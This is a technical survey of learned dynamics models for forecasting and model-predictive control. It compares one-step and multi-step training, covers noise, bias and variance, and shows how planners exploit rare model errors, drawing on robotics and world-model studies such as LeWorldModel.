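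*Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of variance exactly for linear systems. In its formulas for one state variable with |θ| < 1 and no control input, the two-step error from limited data is 4θ² times the one-step error for the rollout and 1 + 3θ² times for the direct model. At θ = 0.5 these multiples are 1 and 1.75, and at θ = 0.9 they are 3.24 and 3.43. The rollout always has the smaller error, and the gap closes as |θ| approaches 1.

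The rollout does better because it builds in the fact that both steps follow the same rule. The direct model is fitted without this constraint to two-step outcomes, which contain the noise of both steps. Somalwar and colleagues also consider a compromise, a one-step model fitted to minimise error over a whole rollout. They prove that, for any stable linear system with a fully observed state, the one-step fit has the lowest error in the limit of large data sets, followed by the compromise and then the direct model. All three errors shrink in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of recorded steps.

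Variance does grow along a rollout, then, but in this setting more data removes it and chaining one-step predictions is still the best method.

### Noisy sensors and hidden state

The ranking changes if the model does not receive the full state. Suppose the system has θ = 0.9 and a state with variance 1, but the sensor adds noise with variance 0.25. The engineer fits a line that predicts the next measurement from the current one. Noise in the input flattens this line, so as the data grows, the coefficient converges to 0.9 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.72 instead of 0.9. Statisticians call this the errors-in-variables problem.

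For predicting one step ahead from a single noisy measurement, 0.72 is the best possible coefficient. The trouble starts when the rollout applies it repeatedly:

| Method | Coefficient one step ahead | Coefficient ten steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible from one measurement | 0.72 | 0.279 |
| One-step fit, rolled out | 0.72 | 0.037 |
| One-step model fitted only to ten-step errors | 0.88 | 0.279 |

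The best ten-step coefficient is 0.8 × 0.9¹⁰, where the factor of 0.8 corrects for sensor noise. The rollout applies this factor ten times instead of once, so it predicts that the state will decay almost to zero. More recordings will not reduce this bias.

The last row shows that a one-step model can make the right ten-step prediction, but one-step training does not find that model. As Rohatgi and colleagues found for sequence models, minimizing the training loss can select the wrong model from an imperfect class. The forecasting paper *When are Direct Multi-step and Iterative Forecasts Identical?* likewise attributes the differences between direct and iterated forecasts mainly to how the model is fitted and exactly how it is misspecified.

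Somalwar and colleagues prove that the general ranking reverses when a linear model treats partial, noisy observations as the full state. The direct model then has the least bias, followed by the compromise and then the one-step rollout. The result extends their earlier paper, *Learning with Imperfect Models* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

One of their examples resembles a cart whose velocity is hidden. The system has two state variables, and the second feeds into the first at every step. The model receives only a noisy measurement of the first. On its own, each variable is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, but the fitted one-step coefficient is 0.99. One can calculate from their matrices that the best coefficient for direct prediction is 0.26 at 25 steps and 0.03 at 50, while rolling out the one-step model gives 0.76 and 0.57.

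The bias can make a controller fail. Somalwar and colleagues simulated a similar system and used each model for MPC with a 20-step horizon, and only the direct model's controller kept the system stable. In a fully observed system, the controller based on the one-step fit approached the best possible cost faster than the one based on the compromise. The direct model's controller also outperformed the compromise's, even though the direct model's predictions were worse, so prediction error alone does not determine how well a controller performs.

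These proofs cover linear systems. Somalwar and colleagues also simulated one nonlinear system, with 300 observations per data set and horizons of 5 to 25 steps, and found the same two rankings.

### What forecasters found

Forecasters have long compared the same methods, usually without control inputs. Ben Taieb and Atiya (2016), in *A Bias and Variance Analysis for Multi-Step-Ahead Time Series Forecasting*, review earlier work on linear models. Most of that work favours direct forecasts when the model class is wrong and finds that recursive forecasts may be better when it is right. In their own study, which included nonlinear models, direct forecasting generally had the smallest bias and did best on long series. A joint model, which outputs the whole horizon at once, had the smallest variance. Overall, they recommend a joint model that forecasts only part of the horizon at a time.

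Green and colleagues show that recursive forecasts need not have more bias than direct ones, because composing a nonlinear function with itself produces a richer function. For example, if a one-step model has terms in the last two values, y and y′, and their product yy′, its two-step forecast also contains y² and y²y′. A direct model of the original form cannot represent those terms.

They tested this on ETTm1, a common forecasting benchmark, with very small neural networks forecasting two steps ahead. Over 50 random seeds, the recursive networks had lower average error than the direct ones on both training and test data, but higher variance. The experiment covers one data set and one short horizon, so it shows only that the usual ordering can fail. In their simulations of linear systems, randomness in the dynamics tended to favour recursion and sensor noise tended to favour direct forecasts,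 which agrees with Somalwar and colleagues. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) treats the choice between the methods as an empirical question.

### Training on several horizons at once

The compromise method, a one-step model trained on its own rollouts, appeals to engineers because it needs no extra parameters and still works with planners that expect one step at a time. Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics*, studied a weighted form of it. The training program rolls the model out for h steps from a recorded state, using the recorded actions, and minimises

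w₁ × (squared error at step 1) + … + wₕ × (squared error at step h)

where the weights add up to 1. The program differentiates through the whole chain of predictions, so it accounts for how a parameter change affects later steps by way of earlier ones. Previous methods had mostly used equal weights, and two of them improved on one-step training only for horizons of up to five steps.

Benechehab and colleagues analysed the loss for h = 2 on a system that moves exactly by s → θs, with noise only in the sensor. The starting state s is known, and o₁ and o₂ are the noisy measurements after one and two steps. Putting all the weight on the first step gives the estimate o₁/s, which is unbiased and has variance σ²/s². Putting all the weight on the second step gives √(o₂/s), whose variance is about

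σ²/(4θ²s²)

They justify the comparison for θ far above 1, which their stable system rules out, but the second variance is smaller than the first whenever |θ| exceeds ½. It is about a third of the first at θ = 0.9 and nearly three times as large at θ = 0.3. An error δ in θ changes the two-step prediction by about 2θδs, while the sensor noise is no larger. The factor 2θ is the k = 2 case of kθᵏ⁻¹, which also amplifies errors in a rollout. When a system amplifies a parameter error, that error is also easier to detect in later measurements.

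The two-step estimate also has disadvantages. The square root makes it biased, and two-step outcomes do not determine the sign of θ, so Benechehab and colleagues assumed it was known. When they put too little weight on the first step, the loss had extra flat points where gradient-based training could get stuck. Equal weights worked best in their simulations, with lower variance than one-step training and no significant bias. Part of this gain may come from using two measurements, since the one-step estimate in this comparison ignores o₂.

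They then trained a neural network with two parameters, s → θ₁ × sigmoid(θ₂s). Here one-step training gave the lowest one-step error even with noise, which they attribute to lower noise levels than in the linear case. Splitting the weight between the two steps made one-step predictions less accurate and two-step predictions more accurate. The average of the two errors was lowest with three quarters of the weight on the first step.

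In a follow-up, *A Study of the Weighted Multi-step Loss Impact on the Predictive Error*, Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues (2024) tested whether better predictions led to better control. They trained models on eight data sets from three simulated tasks and added sensor noise of up to 5% of the states' range. They scored each model by R², the share of variation it predicts, averaged over long horizons. With noise, the multi-step loss improved this score significantly on seven of the eight data sets, and on five of them the benefit increased with the noise.

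The returns hardly improved. On one data set from a task in which a cart swings up a pole, policies trained without noise did slightly better with loss horizons of 2 and 4 than with one-step training, but not with a horizon of 10. With 1% noise, every policy did much worse and the multi-step loss gave no improvement. Choosing the weights to maximise the return instead of R² did not help the ten-step loss either. These results come from a single task, but they contradict the earlier paper's suggestion that multi-step training would be most useful for control when measurements are noisy.

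### Regularised predictive control

Some predictive controllers use no state model. They cut a recording of inputs and outputs into overlapping windows, each with a past and a future part, and look for a weighted sum of windows whose past matches the latest measurements and whose future inputs match the planned ones. Applying the same weights to the recorded future outputs gives the prediction. For a noise-free linear system, this reproduces every possible trajectory if the recorded inputs varied enough, a condition called persistent excitation.

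With noise, the weights may fit random details of the recording. Mazare and Ramezani (2026), in *Projection-Regularized Indirect Data-Driven Predictive Control*, choose the vector of weights g to minimise

½‖(past windows)g − latest measurements‖² + (λ/2)‖g‖²

while matching the planned inputs exactly. A larger λ penalises large weights more. As λ approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary least squares.

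Whether a positive λ reduces the prediction error depends on where the noise enters. Mazare and Ramezani argue that the best λ goes to zero as the data set grows if all the noise is in the sensor. If there is also process noise, meaning random disturbances that move the system itself, they argue that some positive λ beats least squares and that the best λ never falls as process noise grows relative to sensor noise. Their proof uses a bias-variance argument that a small increase in λ adds less squared bias than it removes in variance.

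In the straight-line example, some shrinkage always helped. Mazare and Ramezani attribute the difference here to the inputs and targets coming from the same recording and sharing some sensor errors, a correlation that plain least squares already uses. Shrinkage also cannot undo the flattening caused by noisy inputs. In the earlier example, shrinking the coefficient 0.72 would move it further from 0.9.

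Regularisation brought modest gains in their simulations of a Boeing 747, where each prediction depended on 120 numbers. With about 20 times as many windows as numbers, it made little difference even under process noise. With 1.3 times as many windows, it reduced the mean squared error by about 7%. The reduction was about 20% with 2.6 times as many windows and process noise ten times as large as the sensor noise. Without process noise, there was almost no gain at any data length.

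The regularised controller nevertheless had the lowest average control cost in a separate test with heavy sensor noise, the case where the theory predicts that regularisation won't improve predictions. That test used only ten runs, but it is another sign that control can improve without more accurate predictions.

Regularisation also cannot replace varied data. It keeps the calculation well defined when there are fewer than 120 windows, but then the penalty, rather than the recordings, determines part of the prediction. Good control can make the data less varied, because a system that stays at its target produces little new information. Mazare and Ramezani's adaptive controller therefore always gives some weight to an older recording with more varied inputs.

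### A trade-off in the policy gradient

Papers on imagined rollouts also use "bias" and "variance" to describe estimates of the policy gradient, which is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to raise the expected return. Many methods improve a policy by estimating this gradient. The program rolls the policy out in the model for T steps, adds up the predicted rewards, uses a second network, the critic, to estimate all later rewards, and then differentiates the total.

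A longer rollout relies less on the critic, so it reduces the bias that an inaccurate critic causes. But the derivative of a late state with respect to an early action is a product with one factor for each step between them. If those factors tend to exceed 1, small random differences between rollouts become large differences in the gradient, which raises its variance.

Kubo, Parmas and Ishii (2025), in *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization*, measured both effects. They froze a trained system, picked 2,048 recorded states and simulated 2,048 rollouts from each, for T = 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. As T increased, the bias fell and the variability of the gradient rose on all but one task. But they defined bias as the distance from the gradient at the longest horizon, which came from the same learned model. The measured bias therefore leaves out the model's own errors, and it would tend to fall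 anyway as T approached that horizon.

Their method uses two rollouts of different lengths. The first runs for 20 steps and serves only to collect states the current policy is likely to visit. The second starts from those states and runs for 5 steps to estimate the gradient. On ten simulated tasks with eight seeds each, the combination learned faster than either rollout alone. On five standard tasks, it was at least as data-efficient as MACURA, which adapts its rollout length to the model's uncertainty, and took about one sixteenth of the computing time.

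This success is weak evidence about whether dynamics models have too much variance. The variance of a policy gradient comes from random rollouts within one fixed model, and averaging over more rollouts reduces it without new data. The variance of a dynamics model comes from the limited training data and the random seed. Averaging an ensemble of models can reduce this variance, but averaging more rollouts of the same model cannot.

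### Wider networks and missing data

The bias-variance trade-off in dynamics models is less general than its name suggests. Geman and colleagues wrote in an influential 1992 paper that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance". Neal, Mittal and colleagues tested this in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) by training networks with one hidden layer on 50 resampled versions of each data set and measuring how much their predictions differed. Both bias and variance fell as the networks got wider on three image data sets, on a version of one of them with only 100 training examples, and on a regression task with 80 noisy points from a sine curve.

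They also split the variance into parts due to the random seed and the training data. As the networks became wider, the part due to the seed fell, while the part due to the data rose slowly and then levelled off, so total variance fell. But depth affected variance differently from width, and with 100 examples the bias fell steadily only when they tuned the learning rate separately for each width. In *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019), Neal reports a similar pattern in deep reinforcement learning and concludes that reducing bias with a more complex model need not increase variance.

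An engineer whose rollouts fail therefore has no general reason to choose a smaller network. But Neal and colleagues averaged bias and variance over test inputs that resembled the training data, so their experiments do not show that widening a network reduces its variance on inputs unlike the training data, such as the equivalent of x = 5, which a planner might reach.

Model size matters even less if the cause of the failure is missing from the data, like the cart's unrecorded wall. Suppose the line in the first example bends at x = 4, beyond every recorded input, and the true value at x = 5 is 10σ away from the extended straight line. The squared bias at x = 5 is then 100σ², compared with a variance of 0.26σ². Recording 10,000 transitions from the usual range instead of 100 would cut the variance to 0.0026σ² and leave the bias unchanged. Cross-validation, which chooses a model's complexity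 by its error on held-out data, would not reduce this bias either, or remove selection bias in logged data.

Recording a few extra transitions at x = 5 is far more effective. If the line is straight, ten of them reduce the variance there from 0.26σ² to 0.072σ², and the same reduction would take about 260 extra transitions from the usual range. The ten transitions will also reveal a bend in the line if there is one, which the 260 will not.

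## Simulated robots: planners that find a model's rare errors

In a linear system, the dynamics determine whether an error grows or fades along a rollout. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, measured how errors grow in neural network models of linear systems, three simulated robots and two real ones. They concluded that the system's dynamics often affect rollout error far more than the choice of model. Most of their rollouts used recorded actions, but a planner chooses its own actions, and its search can end on the few inputs where a generally accurate model is wrong.

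### How fast errors grow in different systems

Their main test system had three state variables and one input:

next state = A × state + B × action + noise

The eigenvalues of the matrix A, also called poles, play the same role as θ in a system with one state variable. Lambert and colleagues set all three to the same value ρ, so the system is stable if ρ is below 1. They drew the other entries of A and B at random, applied random actions, trained each model on 100 trajectories and tested it on another 100.

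In stable systems, the error rose for a short time and then levelled off. Its size was similar for all poles below 0.25. Errors became much larger as ρ approached 1, and above 1 they grew too fast to compute or plot. An error can level off and still be large, because a stable system's state stays within limits, which limits how wrong even a poor prediction can be. By the time the error levelled off, the predictions were usually useless for control.

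They then varied other features of the problem:

| Change | Effect on rollout error |
|---|---|
| Removing the random actions | About 100 times smaller |
| Adding process noise | Larger, but no faster growth |
| Going from 3 to 81 state variables, with limits on the entries of A | Somewhat larger, but no faster growth |
| Using a much smaller or larger network | Little change |
| Training on 100 trajectories instead of 10 | Little change |

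This design favours the conclusion that the model matters little. Each trajectory had its own random A and B, so no single model could fit them all, and a model that always predicted zero did about as well as the neural networks. The simulated robots are a fairer test because their physics stayed the same between trajectories. Errors differed widely among a cart-pole, a quadrotor and a robot arm, and no type of model was best on all three.

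Errors on the simulated robots were also about ten times larger when a policy computed each action from the predicted state instead of replaying the recorded actions. A wrong predicted state then leads to an action the robot would not have taken in its true state, which moves the rollout further from the true trajectory. A test that replays recorded actions leaves out this feedback.

Later work has shown that error growth also depends on how the model represents the state. *SkyJEPA* (2026) reports that a quadrotor model's errors accumulated more slowly when it predicted a learned compressed state than when it predicted the physical state directly. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) kept the physics of a cart-pole fixed and passed its state through up to three layers of an invertible nonlinear function before giving it to a world model.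 The function removed no information, but each added layer made rollouts less accurate, and MPC solved the task only with zero or one layer.

Training on several steps does not reliably fix the problem in an unstable system. In *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026), the error of a cart-pole model trained this way grew steadily, while a similar model trained on single steps stayed close to the true trajectory. The multi-step model's error stayed bounded only when a penalty was added to regularise its compressed state.

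### Five robots and one planner

In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) compared models by the reward a planner earned with each one on five simulated robots. They recorded 500 episodes per robot from a model-free policy at five stages of its training, so the data ranged from random movements to expert behaviour. This came to about one hour of experience for the cart-pole and five for the humanoid.

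The planner replanned 50 or 100 times a second. Each time, it sampled 200 or 500 candidate plans, each lasting 0.25 to 1.25 seconds, and started to execute the best one. Lutter and colleagues tuned these settings on the true simulator and kept them fixed for every learned model, so they could attribute differences in reward to the models.

They compared deterministic networks, which output one predicted state, with stochastic ones, which output a mean and a standard deviation. They also varied the number of steps in the training loss, the number of networks in an ensemble and the amount of noise added to the inputs during training. The table shows how two of these choices affected deterministic networks.

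| Robot and task | Multi-step instead of one-step loss | Ensemble instead of one network | Reward with the best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, swing up | Small gain | Up to 20% more reward | Slightly below the true simulator |
| Finger, spin an object | Needed for a high reward | Up to 20% more reward | Slightly below the true simulator |
| Ball in cup, catch | Needed for a high reward | Twice the reward | Slightly below the true simulator |
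| Walker, walk | Small gain | Up to 20% more reward | Slightly below the true simulator |
| Humanoid, stand | No usable model | No usable model | Failure |

Stochastic networks could do about as well, but they depended more on ensembles and often needed input noise. Without the noise, they failed on the ball-in-cup task. The noise addresses a problem with redundant measurements. For example, if a model receives the sine and cosine of an angle, their squares must add up to 1, but small errors in a rollout break this rule. The model has no training data for such impossible states. Adding noise to the training inputs provides examples of them, and the model learns to return to possible states.

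Chua and colleagues found that stochastic ensembles performed better than deterministic ones. Lutter and colleagues found the same with one-step training, but multi-step training removed the difference. Deterministic ensembles did better on new tasks. With models trained on walking data, the planner earned a reward of 504 for running when it used the deterministic ensemble and 301 when it used the stochastic one, compared with 590 in the true simulator.

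A loss over three to five steps worked best. Longer losses kept reducing the prediction error but lowered the reward on the finger and ball-in-cup tasks, an early sign that predictive accuracy and control performance are only weakly related.

Every model failed on the humanoid. The predicted trajectories diverged even with recorded actions, so the errors were not rare. The planner made the problem worse by finding action sequences for which the model predicted that the humanoid would float in midair. At almost every time step, the model predicted a higher reward than the humanoid then received.

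### Through the bottom of the cup

The ball-in-cup failure is more revealing because the model was otherwise good. A string ties the ball to a cup, and the robot must swing the ball up and catch it. Lutter and colleagues used a reward that increases as the ball gets closer to its goal inside the cup. When the ball hangs below the cup, the shortest way to the goal is straight up through the bottom. A plan that takes this route would earn more reward, and sooner, than one that swings the ball around the rim.

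Given recorded actions, the model correctly predicted collisions between the ball and the cup. During planning, however, the search found actions that the model predicted would send the ball through the bottom of the cup, and the planner tried to execute them. Lutter and colleagues concluded that the main problem was exploitation of the model near abrupt changes in the dynamics, rather than a general failure to model contact. Near such a change, a smooth network may predict most collisions correctly but still be wrong for some unusual combination of position, speed and action.

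A test on recorded trajectories is unlikely to find that gap. Song and colleagues prove a rollout bound that requires a small one-step error only on the states and actions that rollouts visit, but during planning the search determines which ones those are. In ball in cup, only models with coarse time steps of 0.04 to 0.05 seconds solved the task, even though their prediction error was about ten times that of a model with 0.02-second steps. Planning can succeed without predicting exactly how the ball bounces, as long as the model never predicts that the ball passes through the cup.

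*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives a similar example from a maze, where a predicted route reaches the goal in three steps instead of seven by cutting through a wall. If people rated routes by how quickly they reached the goal, they might prefer this impossible one. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore train the model on judgements of which of two predicted routes is more physically realistic.

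### Why the chosen plan is usually overrated

A plan's predicted return is its true return plus the model's error. Because the planner picks the plan with the highest predicted return, it tends to select plans with large positive errors, even if the model's errors average zero over all plans.

Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good, and the model's errors in predicting their value are independent Gaussian draws with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The planner picks the plan whose value the model overestimates most, and that overestimate averages 3.24σ.

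In this case the error does no harm, because every plan is equally good. If the true returns also vary, with a standard deviation of τ, some of the chosen plan's apparent advantage is real. For Gaussian returns and independent errors, the real share is

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

With τ = σ, the best-looking of 1,000 plans appears 4.6σ better than average but is only 2.3σ better. Searching more plans still helps on average, because the real advantage grows along with the apparent one.

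Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one plan in 1,000 would fail, but the model predicts a great success. A search over N independent plans finds at least one such plan with probability 1 − 0.999ᴺ.

| Plans searched | Average overrating from Gaussian errors | Chance of finding a flattering failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5σ | 1% |
| 100 | 2.5σ | 10% |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ | 63% |
| 10,000 | 3.9σ | More than 99.99% |

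If the model overstates a failing plan's return by enough to rank it above every other plan, the planner picks that plan whenever its search includes it. A larger search is more likely to include such a plan, so it makes the result worse. Suppose the model overstates the return of one plan in 1,000 by 50 and is right about all the others. Its average error is 0.05 over randomly drawn plans but about 32 over the plans that searches of 1,000 candidates select. At this rate, the 200 and 500 candidates that Lutter and colleagues used would include such a plan 18% and 39% of the time, respectively.

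### When a longer search finds worse plans

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) observed this effect directly. In their Wall task, an agent must move through a door between two rooms. The planner runs the cross-entropy method for 30 iterations with a world model called DINO-WM, sampling 300 action sequences each time and keeping the best 30. For each of 148 problems, Tian and colleagues executed the plan after every iteration, always from the same starting state.

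The plan's success rate peaked at 56% after 11 iterations and fell to 39% after 30, although the predicted cost kept falling throughout. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that the planner had solved at some iteration. In a longer search, the success rate was 28% after 60 iterations.

They also compared candidate plans with one another. At iteration 10, on average 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. By iteration 20, only 44% did. The formula above suggests that this share falls because the candidates' true costs become more alike as the search concentrates on plans that look good, so model errors account for more of the remaining differences in predicted cost. By the same formula, a share of 44% means the errors are slightly more spread out than the true costs.

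Of the 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved at some point, and the other six lost at most 8%.

On Wall, the underlying error was common rather than rare. The recorded positions showed the agent moving half as far as it did in the images, so the model underestimated how far each action would move the agent. The model's loss on held-out data looked normal. Retraining on corrected positions raised the final success rate to 82% and cut the share of lost problems to 5%.

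Keeping actions within the range of the training data reduced the share of lost problems on Wall from 52% to 37%. It made no difference on Cube, a task where a robot arm moves a cube, and where only 3% of the planned actions were out of range. The failing plans on Cube, like those for the ball and cup, mostly combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model predicted wrongly.

Planners that follow the gradient of the predicted cost have the same weakness. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) reports that optimised actions drive a model into states that were rare or absent in its training data, and proposes adding corrected versions of the resulting trajectories to that data.

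### What reduces the effect

The calculation with 1,000 independent plans exaggerates the danger in several ways. First, an MPC planner keeps replanning, so it may drop a plan that depends on a false prediction half a second ahead once it gets a new measurement. On Wall, with searches limited to 10 iterations, the first plan solved 54% of the problems, and replanning once raised this to 88%.

But each new search is also another chance to find an error that makes a plan look better than it is. If one plan in 1,000 has such an error, ten independent searches of 200 plans each would find at least one 86% of the time. The planner may also find the same error repeatedly and keep pulling the ball against the bottom of the cup. The benefit of frequent replanning also depends on the model. On ball in cup and walker, Lutter and colleagues found that replanning less often greatly reduced the reward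 with stochastic models but not with deterministic ones.

Errors also matter less when they are correlated. Similar plans pass through similar states, so the model often makes the same mistake on all of them, which does not change their ranking. If every pair of Gaussian errors has a correlation of 0.9, the average overrating of the plan chosen from 1,000 drops from 3.2σ to 1.0σ. Rare failures can also cluster in certain states. Suppose a tenth of all plans trigger a failure in 1% of the robot's states, and none do elsewhere. The overall rate is still one in 1,000, but a search over 1,000 plans would find a failure that overrates a plan only about 1% of the time, instead of the 63% expected if failures were independent.

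In an iterative search, however, correlation can make the problem worse. Once the cross-entropy method finds a few plans that exploit an error, it samples more plans near them, and many of those will exploit the same error.

Many errors make a plan look worse than it is, so the planner doesn't choose it. The robot loses little reward if another plan is almost as good, but it loses a lot if the model underestimates the reward of every plan that would work, for instance by predicting that the ball always bounces off the rim. In Lutter and colleagues' experiments, apart from those with the humanoid, the most common gap between predicted and obtained reward was zero, although overestimates were frequent.

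### Shorter plans

A more accurate model reduces exploitation but cannot rule it out. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the real environment. It proves that, when states and actions are finite and policies can vary continuously, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or all policies have the same return in either the model or the environment. The proof uses the fact that if the model and the environment ever disagree about which direction of small policy change is best, some small change raises the predicted return and lowers the true one.

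Such a reversal may be too small to matter, so the paper also derives a safe horizon. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the model's next-state distribution and the true one, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. No two policies can then differ by more than ε in one order in the model and by more than ε in the opposite order in reality, provided that the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

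½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

For δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. If the model misses a wall completely, δ is 1 and the safe horizon is 2 steps.

Some later planners look only a few steps ahead. TD-MPC2, a method from 2024, plans three steps and uses a learned value function to estimate all later rewards. To test how much it relies on that function, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the function, along with the learned policy and reward predictor, and planned with the dynamics model alone. On two pole swing-up tasks, horizons of up to 10 steps gave almost random results. With horizons of 20 to 50 steps or more, models trained on the physical state again earned about 900 out of 1,000. Models trained on images reached only about 550 on one task and 400 on the other, because their errors accumulated over the longer rollouts.

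Short plans can also fail with perfect predictions. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) gave a planner the real simulator and let it look five steps ahead on 16 robot-arm tasks. It succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away and 41% when it was twenty steps away. With a learned model, it succeeded 40% of the time at twenty steps, so almost none of that failure was due to prediction error. *IMWM* (2026) reports that replacing a learned model with the true dynamics barely improved a planner limited in how much it could search.

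For humanoids, one alternative is to make each predicted step cover more of the task. *LUCID* (2026) trains a high-level policy on a world model's predictions of the outcomes of whole skills, while a fixed low-level controller controls the joints. The world model therefore doesn't have to predict every joint movement, which the failed humanoid models of 2021 had to do.

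## LeWorldModel: when the less accurate model plans better

An engineer who has trained several models usually plans with the one that has the lowest average error on held-out data. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) questioned this practice in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Training maximises the likelihood of recorded transitions, while the planner maximises reward, and a higher likelihood does not guarantee a higher reward. They called this problem objective mismatch.

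One study compared the likelihood of 1,000 models of a cart-pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot with the reward an MPC planner earned using each model. Models with a higher likelihood on recordings of expert behaviour tended to earn more reward, but there was no clear trend when likelihood was measured on data from the whole state space.

In another experiment, they took a cart-pole model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 and the likelihood rose slightly. An example plan from the altered model resembled the original plan except at one moment, so a small local error may have caused the drop in reward.

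The proposed remedy gave transitions less weight the further they were from an expert's trajectory. It helped when training data were scarce, but it requires a near-optimal trajectory in advance. Models trained only on transitions very close to that trajectory did worse, because the planner moved away from it.

The altered model proves that a model can have a good likelihood and still lead to bad planning. Lambert and colleagues made it fail on purpose, so it can't show why ordinary models fail this way. Several papers from 2026 trace the cause in an unaltered model.

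### Three models of the same two rooms

LeWorldModel is a world model that Maes and colleagues released in 2026. Its encoder compresses a camera image into 192 numbers, the latent state, and its predictor estimates the latent state five time steps later. The training loss is the mean squared error of that prediction, plus a term that stops the encoder from giving every image the same latent state.

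In the TwoRoom task, a point-shaped agent moves between two rooms through a door and must reach the position shown in a goal image. The planner uses the cross-entropy method to search for a 25-step action sequence whose predicted final latent state is closest to the goal image's latent state, measured by squared straight-line distance. It executes all 25 steps and then plans again.

Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, rebuilt LeWorldModel from its code and paper and tested three trained versions on the same 50 episodes. The early version received one of every five actions during training, the corrected version received all five, and the third was the original released model. The table gives one-step error as a fraction of the error from assuming that nothing moves. The distance to the goal is the number of steps between the start and goal images in the recording.

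| Model | One-step error | Goal 25 steps away, 50 allowed | Goal 100 steps away, 50 allowed | Goal 100 steps away, 150 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Released | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Corrected | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

For near goals, more accurate models succeeded more often, although the differences could be due to chance. The corrected model solved 11 episodes that the early model failed, and failed 3 that the early model solved (p = 0.057).

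For far goals, the early model was clearly the best, although it was the least accurate. With 50 steps allowed, it solved 23 episodes that the released model failed and failed only 2 that the released model solved (p = 0.000019). Against the corrected model, the counts were 18 and 1 (p = 0.000076). Each p-value is the chance of a split at least that uneven if a coin toss decided every episode on which the two models disagreed. The released and corrected models did not differ significantly (p = 0.29).

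With the two more accurate models, the agent moved the wrong way or too far. After 50 steps in an arena about 192 units across, it was on average 123 units from the goal with the released model and 117 with the corrected one. It was 111 units away with random actions and 41 with the early model.

These results do not show that accuracy itself harms planning. Singh tested only one trained model of each version, and the early model also differed in other ways, such as receiving one past image instead of three. The far goals are unusual too. No recording is longer than 101 frames, so a goal 100 frames ahead can only come from a recording in which the data-collecting policy ran out of time.

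Singh suggested that an accurate model might lead the planner to commit to extreme actions, but did not test the idea. A follow-up paper found a different explanation.

### A cost that stops rising with distance

Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, first checked whether the corrected model's rollouts broke down. The rollout error, again relative to assuming that nothing moves, was 0.09 after 25 steps, the planner's horizon, and 0.19 after 75. Accuracy therefore declined slowly, though an average over recorded actions could still hide rare failures.

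The planning cost had a more obvious fault. Singh rendered images of the agent at many positions and compared the distances between their latent states with the true distances:

| True distance between positions | 0–20 | 20–40 | 60–80 | 100–120 | 150–300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean latent distance | 15.9 | 18.5 | 20.0 | 20.7 | 19.9 |

Beyond about 80 units the latent distance hardly changes, and beyond 120 it falls slightly. A planner that minimises this distance therefore gets almost no guidance when it is far from the goal, and can sometimes reduce the distance by moving further away. A linear formula recovers the agent's position from the latent state almost perfectly (R² = 0.99), but the straight-line distance between latent states does not reflect how far apart the positions are.

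Singh then tried two replacements for the cost, leaving the encoder and predictor unchanged. One decodes the two positions and measures the distance between them. The other is a small network that estimates how many steps separate two images. Singh trained it on the time between frames in the recordings, without using positions. The table shows the results for far goals with 150 steps allowed.

| Model | Planning cost | Goals reached | Episodes gained and lost | p-value |
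|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | Latent distance | 13 of 50 (26%) | – | – |
| Corrected | Decoded position | 44 of 50 (88%) | 31 and 0 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Corrected | Learned number of steps | 49 of 50 (98%) | 37 and 1 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Released | Latent distance | 7 of 50 (14%) | – | – |
| Released | Decoded position | 35 of 50 (70%) | 28 and 0 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Released | Learned number of steps | 17 of 50 (34%) | 13 and 3 | 0.02 |

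The most accurate predictor is now also the best planner, ahead of the early model's 80%. Singh reports no results for the early model with the new costs, so that comparison changes both the model and the costs. The corrected and released models were tested with the same costs, and the more accurate one plans better under both costs.

Across four trained versions, the better a model's latent distance ranked true distances, the more often the model reached far goals. The corrected model was more accurate than the released one and also reached more far goals, so Singh's additional claim that success ran opposite to predictive accuracy is not quite right.

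The learned cost may beat decoded position because it accounts for the wall. For positions equally far apart, the learned cost is 24% higher when they are in different rooms than when they share a room, whereas latent distance is 4% lower. Singh's first paper gives a reason for caution, because an apparent effect of the wall disappeared there after corrections to the planner and model. In a test on 110 pairs of goals matched for distance, the early model reached 79% of goals in the same room and 40% of those across the wall. The gap shrank from 39 points to 13 when Singh corrected how the planner supplied actions, and the corrected model had no gap.

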